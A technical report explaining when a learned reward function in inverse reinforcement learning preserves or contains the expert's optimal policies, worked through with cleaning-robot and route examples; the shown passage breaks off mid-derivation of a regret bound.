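# Whether a learned reward function recovers the expert's set of optimal policies

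## Rewards, optimal policies and what a learner sees of an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an expert's reward function from their behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone supplies this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem arises when people can watch a skilled driver or pilot but can't write down a formula for good driving or flying. Related methods infer the reward from judgements instead, usually by asking people to pick the better of two pieces of behaviour.

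Many different rewards fit the same behaviour, so the learned reward, R̂, which the algorithm outputs, may differ from the true reward, R*, which the expert is assumed to pursue. R̂ can still be useful even if it differs from R* in every value. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, someone who just wants an optimal policy only needs a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. This relation is equality between the two sets of optimal policies. A weaker relation, containment, requires only that every policy optimal under R̂ is also optimal under R*.

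### Environments, policies and regret

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for landing in state s' after taking action a in state s, a start distribution over states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward R(s,a). "Markov" means that the odds of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. Take the reward away and what remains is the environment. (Some authors let the reward depend on the next state too. Averaging over the next state turns such a reward into an R(s,a) with the same expected returns.)

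A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. The return of a run is the discounted sum R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives. J(π) is the expected return of π from the start distribution. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and the Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a in s and following π from then on. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

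Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V^π(s')

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

An optimal policy maximises J. There can be many, but they share one optimal value function V* and one optimal Q-function Q*, at least under the usual definition of V* and Q* as the best values achievable from each state. OPT(R) is the set of all optimal policies under R in a given environment, so the expert's set is OPT(R*). The regret of a policy is the true return lost by following it instead of an optimal one.

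For example, suppose a cleaning robot has two states, its dock and a room. It starts in the dock, where it can wait there or leave for the room. In the room, it can clean and stay there, or return to the dock. Waiting earns 1 per step, cleaning earns 3, leaving and returning earn 0, and γ is 0.5.

From the room, cleaning forever has a return of 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6. From the dock, leaving to clean forever has a return of 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3, and waiting forever has a return of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The optimal policy is therefore to leave and clean, with V*(dock) = 3 and V*(room) = 6, and a robot that waits at the dock forever has a regret of 3 − 2 = 1.

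The Q-function shows where the loss occurs. Q*(dock, leave) is 3, while Q*(dock, wait), the value of waiting once and acting optimally afterwards, is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Each wait therefore has a shortfall of 0.5, and the discounted shortfalls, 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, add up to the regret of 1. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (Hidajat, 2026) gives the general identity for finite-horizon problems, where a policy's regret is the expected sum of such shortfalls along its path.

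If waiting earned 1.5 instead of 1, waiting and leaving would both be worth 3 in the dock. The dock would then be a tie, which is a state in which two or more actions are optimal under the same reward. The robot could wait, leave or toss a coin each time, and all of these policies would be in OPT(R).

A policy can maximise J and still choose a suboptimal action in a state it never reaches. Suppose waiting earned 4. The best plan from the dock would be to wait forever, and a policy that did so would have the same J whether it would clean or return if it were in the room. Returning would still be a mistake, worth 4, while cleaning would be worth 6. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a stricter definition of "optimal" than maximising J, under which a policy must take only optimal actions in every state, visited or not. The two definitions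 agree whenever the start distribution gives every state some probability.

### Occupancy measures and the triangle

Policies are awkward to compare directly, because changing one action changes which states come up later. The occupancy measure gets around this. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define it as the normalised discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

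d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. Since the return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often and how early it arrives, it depends on the policy only through these frequencies. Treat the reward and the occupancy as vectors with one entry per state-action pair, and the normalised return is their dot product, r·d. Dividing by 1 − γ gives J. (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, leave out the factor 1 − γ in their definition, so for them the dot product is J itself.) The robot has three distinct occupancies from deterministic policies:

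| Policy | d(wait, leave, clean, return) | r·d | J | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait forever | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Leave, then clean forever | (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) | 3/2 | 3 | 0 |
| Leave and return, over and over | (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

There are four deterministic policies but only three rows, because a robot that never leaves the dock has the same occupancy whatever it would have done in the room. Dividing d(s,a) by the total for state s converts an occupancy back to a policy. If that total is zero, the choice of action in s is arbitrary.

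Which vectors are possible occupancies? They must be non-negative, and they must balance: the discounted frequency of each state equals its share from the start distribution plus γ times the flow into it from other state-action pairs (and from itself). In symbols,

Σ_a d(s,a) = (1 − γ)μ₀(s) + γ Σ_s',a' P(s|s',a') d(s',a')

where μ₀ is the start distribution. These are linear conditions, so the solutions form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Its corners are exactly the occupancies of the deterministic policies, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves, and randomising policies fill in the rest. Finding an optimal policy becomes a linear programme: maximise r·d over the polytope.

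For the robot, the polytope is a triangle with the three rows of the table as its corners. If we plot each policy's return as a height above its occupancy in the triangle, the heights form a flat surface, because return is linear in the occupancy. The reward determines how this surface tilts. Its highest part is usually a single corner, here "leave, then clean". With a tie in the dock, the whole edge between "wait" and "leave, then clean" is highest, so every point on that edge is optimal. If the surface is level, the whole triangle is optimal. The corner, the edge and the whole triangle are all faces of the polytope. In general, the optimal occupancies under any reward form a face, and OPT(R) is the set of policies whose occupancies lie in that face.

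The picture also shows why numerical closeness is a poor way to compare rewards. Hidajat, who works with losses to minimise instead of rewards, groups them into cones according to the face they make optimal, so moving within a cone doesn't change which policies are optimal. Raising the robot's reward for cleaning from 3 to 3,000 leaves the same corner optimal, but raising its reward for waiting from 1.49 to 1.51 makes a different corner optimal. Those two values for waiting give optimal sets with no policy in common, although a robot that waits when the true reward for waiting is 1.49 has a regret of only 0.02.

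### The inverse problem and the reward that explains everything

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the inverse problem to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on optimal control. Ng and Russell gave the problem its standard form for MDPs in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The problem is easier if the learner knows the expert's entire policy, but realistically it has only a finite set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions.

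For the easy version Ng and Russell worked out which rewards qualify. They let the reward depend on the state alone and relabel the actions so that the expert always takes a₁. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, gives their condition, which must hold for every other action a:

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. The expression (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the expert's value function, since V = R + γP_a₁V. The condition therefore means that, from every state, the expert's action leads on average to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would. A reward is consistent if the expert's policy is optimal under it, and the feasible reward set is the set of all consistent rewards.

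When R = 0, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true for any expert in any environment. Every policy has the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell saw that this all-zero reward always solves the problem as stated, and they called the general difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards fits the observed policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) notes that constant rewards have the same flaw. The entries of an occupancy add up to 1, so a constant reward c gives r·d = c for every policy, and every policy is again optimal.

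Some of these empty rewards are hard to spot because they look like a definite set of preferences. Suppose the robot earned 1 for leaving the dock, −1 for each step of cleaning, −2 for returning and 0 for waiting. Every policy would then have a return of exactly 0 from the dock. (Leaving and cleaning forever, for instance, gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 0.) Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward, for some function Φ of the state, and leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. The rewards in this example come from applying it to the zero reward, with Φ = 0 in the dock and 2 in the room.

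Most algorithms rule such rewards out, but the data cannot justify this, because an agent whose true reward is zero can behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with a goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a method guaranteed to identify the zero reward would therefore have to misidentify the agent with the goal. Ruling out zero relies on the reasonable assumption that the expert cares about something.

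Copying the expert's behaviour is often enough, but a copied policy covers only the situations in which somebody watched the expert. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from example routes. If it copies the expert's turns, it fails at an intersection the expert never visited, and small errors make this worse because each one carries the robot further from the states in the demonstrations. If it has instead learned a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan its own route. A learned reward can also be used to plan again after a move from a simulator to the real world or when a new constraint is added, the cases that motivate Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. Ng and Russell called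 the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Sometimes researchers are interested in the reward itself. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions health economists who want to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, which a program that imitates physicians would not show them. All of these uses depend on finding a suitable reward, though, and Lazzati and Metelli stress that rewards which explain the same behaviour equally well can lead to different behaviour in a new setting.

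### From the expert's reward to the data

An algorithm that infers an expert's reward from behaviour must assume a behaviour model, which is a rule for how the reward produces the expert's choices. Three such models are common for demonstrations, and learning from judgements requires a separate one.

Ng and Russell assume an **exactly optimal expert**, whose policy is some member of OPT(R*). This assumption does not determine which action the expert takes when several are optimal.

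**The Boltzmann-rational expert.** This expert is noisy but takes better actions more often. Its policy π(a|s) is proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where a larger β means less noise. With the original rewards, the robot in its dock has a Q* value of 3 for leaving and 2.5 for staying, so it leaves about 62% of the time when β = 1 and more than 99% when β = 10.

The **maximum-entropy expert** maximises the return plus a bonus for entropy, which rewards keeping its choices random. Its policy has the same exponential form, but with Q* replaced by a "soft" Q-function that includes future bonuses. At β = 1 the robot leaves the dock only about 55% of the time, because the near-even choice in the dock earns a larger bonus than the lopsided one in the room. Economists derived the same choice probabilities from an agent that maximises reward plus a private random shock to each option, and Kang proves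 the equivalence.

**Pairwise comparisons.** A judge sees two trajectories, or fragments of them, and picks the one with the higher return under R*. In the noisy version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of picking the first rises with its return minus the second's, and is one half when the returns are equal. The judge doesn't have to perform the task, so the method also suits tasks that people can recognise but not do, such as a simulated robot's backflip.

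## Which relation to the expert's optimal policies to require

Suppose a driver can cross a town by one of three routes, Left, Middle or Right. The true rewards are (1, 1, 0), in that order, and the trip then ends. Left and Middle tie, so OPT(R*) contains every policy that avoids Right, including those that choose randomly between Left and Middle. The expert always goes Left, so its behaviour doesn't show that Middle is equally good.

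The table lists five possible learned rewards. The last column gives the highest true regret among the policies optimal under each learned reward, which is what a user risks if ties between those policies are broken badly.

| Learned reward | Routes optimal under it | Consistent? | Containment? | Equality? | Worst true regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0) | Left, Middle, Right | yes | no | no | 1 |
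| (1, 0, 1) | Left, Right | yes | no | no | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | Left | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | Middle | no | yes | no | 0 |
| (5, 5, 2) | Left, Middle | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

Most inverse reinforcement learning starts from consistency. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes the feasible reward set, the set of all consistent rewards, as the entire set of objectives that the expert may be optimising. If the expert is optimal, this set contains R*, so it is a sound summary of what the demonstrations show. Picking one member and optimising it is riskier. Under (1, 0, 1), going Left is optimal, but so is going Right, and an optimiser could return either.

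Consistency is a condition only on the expert's policy, but a user who optimises R̂ may get another policy in OPT(R̂). The user therefore needs containment, which is a condition on every policy in OPT(R̂). If containment holds, any policy that is exactly optimal under R̂ has zero true regret, however the optimiser breaks ties.

Under the reward function (0, 1, 0), the expert gives up a reward of 1 on every trip, so no method that checks the fit to the demonstrations would choose this function. It would do no harm, though, because a driver who optimises it always goes Middle.

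Equality adds something only for users who want more than one good policy. Under (1, 0, 0), going Middle appears to earn 1 less than the best route, when it is actually optimal. This error doesn't affect someone who just needs a route, but it matters to someone who wants to pick the most fuel-efficient of the optimal routes, or to use R̂ to grade other drivers, since a driver who went Middle would be marked down unfairly. Containment is enough for training a single policy with a reliable optimiser.

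### Value alignment and two sets of rewards

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) bases its definition of an aligned robot on containment. Its goal is a kind of "driver's test" that a person can give a robot to check that it acts on the person's values, which the paper assumes a reward function can represent. In this report's notation, the person's reward function is R* and the robot's is R̂.

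Their first definition concerns policies. A policy π is ε-value aligned in an environment if

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

with both values computed under R*. Exact value alignment is the case ε = 0. A driver who goes Right on one trip in ten loses 0.1 per trip on average, so that policy is 0.1-value aligned but not exactly aligned.

To get from policies to rewards, Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it takes only actions with the highest Q* under its own reward. A rational robot could be following any policy in OPT(R̂). They conclude that it is exactly value aligned if OPT(R̂) ⊆ OPT(R*). They then define two sets:

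- The consistent reward set of a policy π is {R : π ∈ OPT(R)}. This is the feasible reward set under another name.
- The aligned reward set of a true reward R* is {R : OPT(R) ⊆ OPT(R*)}.

The first set depends on a policy, which a learner can observe, while the second depends on R*, which the learner doesn't know. Brown and colleagues can use the second set, which they turn into a test made of half-spaces, because their tester already has a reward in mind.

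A reward in the first set may not be in the second, because it can make other routes optimal besides the expert's. When the expert goes Left, a reward (l, m, r) is consistent if l ≥ m and l ≥ r. These two inequalities define a wedge. On its boundary, Left ties with another route, which may not be a good one. The reward (1, 0, 1) lies on the face where l = r, and (0, 0, 0) lies on the edge where the two faces meet. Brown and colleagues make the general point that, even after excluding the zero reward, boundary rewards can have several optimal policies, some of which may be bad.

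Inside the wedge, both inequalities are strict and Left is the only optimal route, so containment holds. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a general version for finite-horizon problems. If every action the expert doesn't take is strictly worse than the one the expert takes, the expert's policy is the only optimal one, at least when that policy is deterministic.

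The boundary also contains good rewards, including (5, 5, 2) and the true reward, (1, 1, 0). A learner that requires strict inequalities gets containment but rules out equality whenever R* has a tie that the expert's behaviour doesn't reveal.

Brown and colleagues also call consistency a necessary condition for alignment. This is true if the expert's policy is the only optimal policy under R*, because OPT(R̂) is never empty and so can only be contained in OPT(R*) if it consists of that one policy. It is false when several policies are optimal under R*. By their definition, (0, 1, 0) is in the aligned reward set of (1, 1, 0), although it is inconsistent with an expert who always goes Left.

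### Every state, or only the states a policy reaches

Brown and colleagues use the strict sense of "optimal", which covers unvisited states too. In this sense, containment reduces to a condition on actions:

In every state, each action optimal under R̂ is optimal under R*.

If the condition holds, a policy that takes only R̂-optimal actions also takes only R*-optimal ones. If it fails, some state s has an action a that is optimal under R̂ but not under R*. A policy that takes a in s, and any R̂-optimal actions elsewhere, is then in OPT(R̂) but not in OPT(R*). So it is enough to compare the two rewards' lists of optimal actions in each state, rather than two infinite sets of policies. For equality, the two lists must be identical in every state.

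Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, argue that the strict sense is too demanding when the learner has only a fixed set of recordings. The older definition of the feasible set requires the expert's action to be the best in every state, whereas theirs requires only that the expert's policy maximise J. This gives a larger set, though the two sets coincide if the expert visits every state. They consider optimality in states the expert never reaches unnecessary for training a policy that does well from the starting state, and impossible to enforce because no recording shows what the expert would do there.

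Now suppose that Right leads to a river, which the driver can cross by a bridge (true reward 0) or a ford (true reward −5). The bridge is the better crossing, so the three routes are still worth 1, 1 and 0. Suppose also that γ = 0.5 and that R̂ gives 1 for Left, 1 for the ford and 0 for everything else. Under R̂, going Right is worth 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, less than the 1 for Left.

Containment fails in the strict sense, because at the river the ford is optimal under R̂ but not under R*. It holds when policies are judged only from the start, because a driver who optimises R̂ always goes Left and never reaches the river. The ε-value alignment of Brown and colleagues is strict in the same way. A policy that goes Left but would take the ford at the river has no regret from the start, but is only 5-value aligned.

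For containment from the start, the condition above need only hold at states that some policy optimal under R̂ can reach. These may differ from the states the expert visited. For example, a driver who optimises (0, 1, 0) goes Middle, so the condition must hold at any junction along Middle, even though no demonstration covers it. Lazzati and colleagues' argument that unvisited states are irrelevant applies to policies that copy the expert's actions wherever the expert goes, since these policies stay out of unvisited states. It does not extend to every policy optimal under R̂. If R̂ has a tie between Left and Right, other optimal policies go to the river.

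Skalse and colleagues show that if an optimal expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time, its trajectories leave the reward in unvisited states almost unconstrained, but the reward for entering those states may have to compensate. For example, if R̂ gave 5 for the ford instead of 1, going Right would be worth 2.5 and would become the best route. To prevent this, R̂ would have to give less than −1.5 for going Right.

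Containment from the start is enough if the trained policy's starting states follow the start distribution and the transition probabilities are correct. It covers unlucky transitions that the environment already models, because the states they lead to count as reachable. The strict version also prevents a driver from losing 5 at the ford if an unexpected diversion sends them to the river.

### The exact condition for equality

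Skalse and colleagues prove exactly which rewards have the same optimal policies as a given one, using the strict sense of "optimal". They call a change from R* to R̂ an optimality-preserving transformation if there is a function Ψ, which assigns a number to each state, such that for every state s and action a

R̂(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) Ψ(s') ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality if and only if a is optimal in s under R*. Their theorem is that OPT(R̂) = OPT(R*) exactly when such a Ψ exists.

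The function Ψ looks arbitrary, but it turns out to be V* for the new reward. Every state has at least one optimal action under R*, and for that action the two sides are equal. For all other actions the left side is smaller. So Ψ(s) is the maximum of the left side over all actions:

Ψ(s) = max_a [R̂(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) Ψ(s')]

This is the Bellman optimality equation for R̂, whose only solution is the optimal value function under R̂. The left side of the original condition is therefore Q*(s,a) under R̂. An action is optimal under R̂ when its Q* equals the value of the state, and the condition makes this true for exactly the actions that are optimal under R*. Conversely, if the two rewards have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function of R̂ serves as Ψ.

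In the three-route example, Ψ is 0 once the trip is over, so R̂ must equal Ψ(fork) for Left and Middle and be smaller for Right. The rewards (5, 5, 2), (5, 5, 4.9) and (5, 5, −1000) all meet this condition with Ψ(fork) = 5. The reward (1, 0, 0) fails because Ψ(fork) must be 1, but Middle, which is optimal under R*, gets 0. The reward (1, 0, 1) also gives Right a value of 1, even though Right is not optimal under R*.

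The condition can also serve as a recipe for building rewards. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as picking an arbitrary new value function and then adjusting the reward to respect it. Take the cleaning robot, for which the optimal actions were to leave the dock and to clean in the room, with γ = 0.5. Choose Ψ(dock) = 10 and Ψ(room) = 0, so that being in the room is worth nothing. The four rewards then have to satisfy:

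- Leaving earns exactly 10 − 0.5 × 0 = 10.
- Cleaning earns exactly 0 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.
- Waiting earns less than 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5.
- Returning earns less than 0 − 0.5 × 10 = −5.

Setting the reward for waiting to 4 and the reward for returning to −6 completes the reward function. Cleaning gets a reward of 0, and the robot's only optimal policy is still to leave the dock and clean forever.

Positive scaling and potential shaping are special cases. Multiplying R* by a positive constant c multiplies every value by c, so the condition holds with Ψ = cV*. Potential shaping with a function Φ lowers both Q*(s,a) and V*(s) by Φ(s), so the condition holds with Ψ = V* − Φ. Applying both changes to (1, 1, 0) gives the reward (5, 5, 2). Tripling gives (3, 3, 0), and shaping with Φ = −2 at the fork and 0 at the end of the trip then adds 2 to each route.

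These special cases are much more restrictive than the general condition. Shaping leaves the shortfall of each suboptimal action, V*(s) − Q*(s,a), unchanged, and scaling multiplies all the shortfalls by the same constant. A general optimality-preserving transformation can change each shortfall separately, as long as every shortfall stays positive.

### Requiring the same ranking of all policies

That freedom is harmless if the optimiser finds an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical reinforcement learning algorithms often come with no such guarantee, so it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies and not just the top of it. The three-route example is too simple to show the difference, since any reward that makes Left and Middle tie above Right ranks every policy correctly. The robot's new reward does show it:

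| Policy | True return | Return under the new reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave, then clean forever | 3 | 10 |
| Wait forever | 2 | 8 |
| Leave and return, over and over | 0 | 9⅓ |

The same policy is best under both rewards, but the order of the other two differs. Suppose training starts from a robot that waits in its dock and stops at one that shuttles back and forth. The robot's score under the new reward improves from 8 to 9⅓, while its true regret rises from 1 to 3.

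Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling. (If rewards can depend on the next state, it is also possible to move reward between next states without changing the average.) Shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so the returns under two such rewards are related by

J_R̂(π) = c J_R*(π) + constant, with c > 0.

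This relation is strong because it covers the size of mistakes as well as their order. Under (5, 5, 2), c is 3, so a policy that falls 0.3 short of the best return under R̂ falls 0.1 short under R*. But the user needs to know the scale. The reward (1, 1, 0.99) also ranks every policy correctly, but an optimiser that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best return could go Right every time.

A result in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) helps explain why equality allows so much more than this. Suppose we add a fixed term F to a reward and want the optimal policies to stay the same whatever the original reward was. They must then stay the same when the original reward is zero and every policy is optimal, so every policy must also be optimal under F alone. This means that F gives all policies the same return, and adding it to any reward preserves the whole ranking. The robot's new reward could reorder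 the lower ranks only because its construction used the list of actions that were optimal under one particular R*.

Exact agreement on the ranking is a lot to ask of a learned reward, so a graded version is useful. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls a distance d between rewards "sound" if there is a constant U such that, whenever π₂ has at least as high a return as π₁ under R̂,

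J_R*(π₁) − J_R*(π₂) ≤ U · (max J_R* − min J_R*) · d(R*, R̂).

In other words, if an optimiser moves from π₁ to π₂ because π₂ has a higher return under R̂, the loss in true return, as a share of the gap between the best and worst true returns, is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between R̂ and the true reward. The paper constructs distances that also give a matching lower bound on the worst such loss, and these are zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. The robot's new reward is some distance from the true one by such a measure, even though both have the same optimal policy.

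## Choosing a reward from demonstrations so that containment holds

In the simplest setting, a learner can guarantee containment even though it does not observe the reward with which R̂ is compared. In this setting, the expert is exactly optimal, the learner knows the environment and the expert's whole policy, and the user will optimise R̂ in that same environment. Real experts are rarely optimal, and later sections drop these assumptions. In this section, "optimal" means maximising J from the start distribution unless stated otherwise.

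### The feasible reward set is a cone

Let d_e be the expert's occupancy. The expert is optimal under a reward r if no policy has a higher return:

r·(d_e − d) ≥ 0 for every occupancy d.

For each d, this is one linear inequality in the entries of r. Checking the corners of the polytope is enough, because every other occupancy is a weighted average of corners.

The cleaning robot's polytope was a triangle, so an expert that leaves the dock and cleans has only two other corners to beat. Write w, l, c and b for the rewards for waiting, leaving, cleaning and going back to the dock. The reward is consistent if

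(l + c)/2 − w ≥ 0 (the expert does at least as well as waiting forever)

(l + c)/2 − (2l + b)/3 ≥ 0 (the expert does at least as well as going back and forth).

The four numbers matter only through these two gaps. If we plot one gap against the other, the consistent rewards fill a quarter of the plane. The true reward, with gaps of 1/2 and 3/2, is well inside that quarter. On each edge, the expert ties with one of the bad policies. The empty rewards, which make every policy optimal, are at the corner, where both gaps are zero.

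In general, the consistent rewards form a convex cone, since multiplying a consistent reward by a positive number or adding two of them preserves every inequality. It is the normal cone of the polytope at d_e, the set of directions in which no point of the polytope lies further out than d_e. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by keeping only the non-negative rewards in this cone whose entries add up to 1. This rules out no set of optimal policies, because adding a constant to a reward or rescaling it leaves its optimal policies unchanged.

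Listing the corners quickly becomes impractical. An environment with 20 states and 4 actions has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, about a trillion. Linear programming offers a shorter test, which Kim and colleagues use. A reward r is consistent if and only if there are numbers v(s), one per state, with

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s') for every s and a

(1 − γ) Σ_s μ₀(s) v(s) = r·d_e.

The inequalities make v an upper bound on the value of any policy, and the equation means that the expert attains this bound. The 20-state environment now needs 80 inequalities and one equation. If the expert must be optimal in every state, v is the expert's value function, and the test reduces to Ng and Russell's condition.

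It is also possible to write down every consistent reward directly. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula for finite-horizon problems, with optimality required in every state. Its discounted version is

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s') − A(s,a).

Here V is any function of the state, and A(s,a) is 0 for the actions the expert takes and any non-negative number for the others. V is then the optimal value function under r, and A(s,a) is the shortfall of each action. The exact condition for equality in the previous section had the same form, but required a positive shortfall for every action suboptimal under R*. Consistency allows a shortfall of zero for an action the expert never takes, which is how bad policies become optimal under R̂.

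### Why an interior reward gives containment

The remedy is to stay away from the edges of the set. A point is in the relative interior of a convex set if a straight line from any other point of the set can pass through it and continue a little further without leaving the set. ("Relative" allows for flat sets, such as a disc in three-dimensional space, which have no interior in the ordinary sense.) The central result is:

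*Let C be a convex set of consistent rewards that contains R\*. If R̂ is in the relative interior of C, then OPT(R̂) ⊆ OPT(R\*).*

If R̂ = R*, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, draw a line from R* to R̂ and continue it slightly, to a point R'' that is still in C. Since R̂ lies between R* and R'',

R̂ = λR* + (1 − λ)R'', with 0 < λ < 1.

Now take any occupancy d that is optimal under R̂ and compare it with the expert's:

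R̂·(d_e − d) = λ R*·(d_e − d) + (1 − λ) R''·(d_e − d).

The left side is 0, because the expert is optimal under R̂ too. Neither term on the right can be negative, because the expert is optimal under both R* and R''. Both terms must therefore be 0, so d has the same true return as the expert and is optimal under R*.

In the three-route example, the true reward is (1, 1, 0) for Left, Middle and Right, and the expert always goes Left. The reward (1, 0.5, 0) is the average of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Going Right earns 1 less than going Left under the true reward, and it earns no more than Left under (1, 0, 0) because Left is optimal there too, so Right can't be optimal under the average.

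The proof works for any true reward R* in C, so the learner doesn't need to know which one it is. Choosing a reward on the boundary is riskier. If C is the whole feasible set, a boundary reward has at least one optimal policy that isn't optimal under the interior rewards, so containment fails if R* is in the interior. Containment holds for the reward (5, 5, 2) when R* is (1, 1, 0), but if R* were (1, 0, 0), a driver who optimised (5, 5, 2) might go Middle and lose 1 unit of true reward.

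Kim and colleagues prove a sharper result for any R̂ in the relative interior of the whole feasible set. The optimal occupancies under R̂ are then exactly the smallest face of the occupancy polytope that contains d_e. Each face of the polytope comes from setting some entries of d to zero, so this face contains every occupancy that is zero wherever the expert's is. OPT(R̂) therefore consists of the policies that, in each state they reach, take only actions the expert sometimes takes there. If the expert is deterministic, these policies all follow the expert exactly.

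The central result is useful beyond this case because C can be smaller than the whole feasible set. Suppose the learner knows that Left and Middle are equally good, perhaps because they are two lanes of one road. The consistent rewards that fit this knowledge have l = m ≥ r, and those in the relative interior have l = m > r, which makes both Left and Middle optimal. Containment still holds, and the user gets a good policy, going Middle, that the expert never demonstrated.

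The condition that C contains R* matters just as much. Suppose the learner describes routes by features that are identical for Left and Right, so every reward it can express has l = r. The consistent rewards then have l = r ≥ m, and (1, 0, 1) is in their relative interior. This reward makes Right optimal, so containment fails, because R* is not in C. The problem is obvious when the features are so poor that only the zero reward is consistent. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, show that this happens for rewards linear in the features if, at every step, no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the alternatives. The central result would then guarantee containment only if the true reward were also zero.

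### What the expert must demonstrate for equality

An interior reward of the full feasible set makes optimal exactly the policies built from the expert's own actions. Equality therefore holds if these are all the optimal policies there are:

The expert must sometimes take every action that an optimal policy could take, in every state that an optimal policy could reach.

An expert who only goes Left doesn't meet this condition. The true reward (1, 1, 0) is then on the boundary of the wedge of consistent rewards, and no method could learn from the demonstrations alone that Middle is optimal.

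If the expert goes Middle once in a hundred trips, Middle must be optimal too, and the feasible set shrinks from the wedge to the flat set l = m ≥ r. The true reward is now in the relative interior, and every reward there has the same optimal policies as R*. Metelli and colleagues note that the feasible set depends on which actions the expert plays, not on their probabilities, because an optimal expert gives positive probability only to optimal actions.

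This is a demanding condition. Someone who drives to work by the same route every day reveals no ties, however long the learner watches.

### What a nearly optimal policy can lose

Containment covers policies that are exactly optimal under R̂, and most optimisers stop a little short of that. The mixture in the proof also gives a bound for this case. Suppose

R̂ = λR* + R'', with λ > 0 and R'' consistent.

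(The factor 1 − λ has gone into R'', which stays consistent when rescaled.) Let π be a policy whose return under R̂ is within ε of the best. The expert is optimal under R̂, so

ε ≥ J_R̂(π_e) − J_R̂(π) = λ[J_R*(π_e) − J_R*(π)] + [J_R''(π_e) − J_R''(π)].

The last bracket is not negative, because the expert is optimal under R''. Dropping it leaves λ times the regret of π, so

regret of π ≤ ε/λ.

Let R* = (1, 1, 0) and let R̂ be the interior reward (1, 0.9, 0.9). Subtracting λR* from R̂ leaves (1 − λ, 0.9 − λ, 0.9). Left stays optimal under this remainder as long as 1 − λ ≥ 0.9, so the largest λ is 0.1 and the bound is 10ε. A driver who always goes Right is 0.1 short of the best return under R̂ and 1 short under R*, which is exactly what the bound allows.

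The bound is always this tight when λ is as large as possible. R̂ − λR* is consistent if every policy's shortfall under R̂ is at least λ times its true regret. The largest λ is therefore the smallest ratio of shortfall to true regret, which some policy attains. This λ is 0.5 for (1, 0.5, 0.5) and 1 for (1, 0, 0). Multiplying R̂ by 10 multiplies both λ and ε by 10, so λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of R̂.

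A learner can't compute λ without knowing R*, but it can compute a lower bound if it knows the range of the true rewards. Suppose they lie between 0 and 1. The true normalised return of d is then below the expert's by at most D(d_e, d), the fraction of the occupancy that would have to move to turn one into the other (half the sum of the absolute differences). So if

R̂·(d_e − d) ≥ ρ D(d_e, d) for every corner d,

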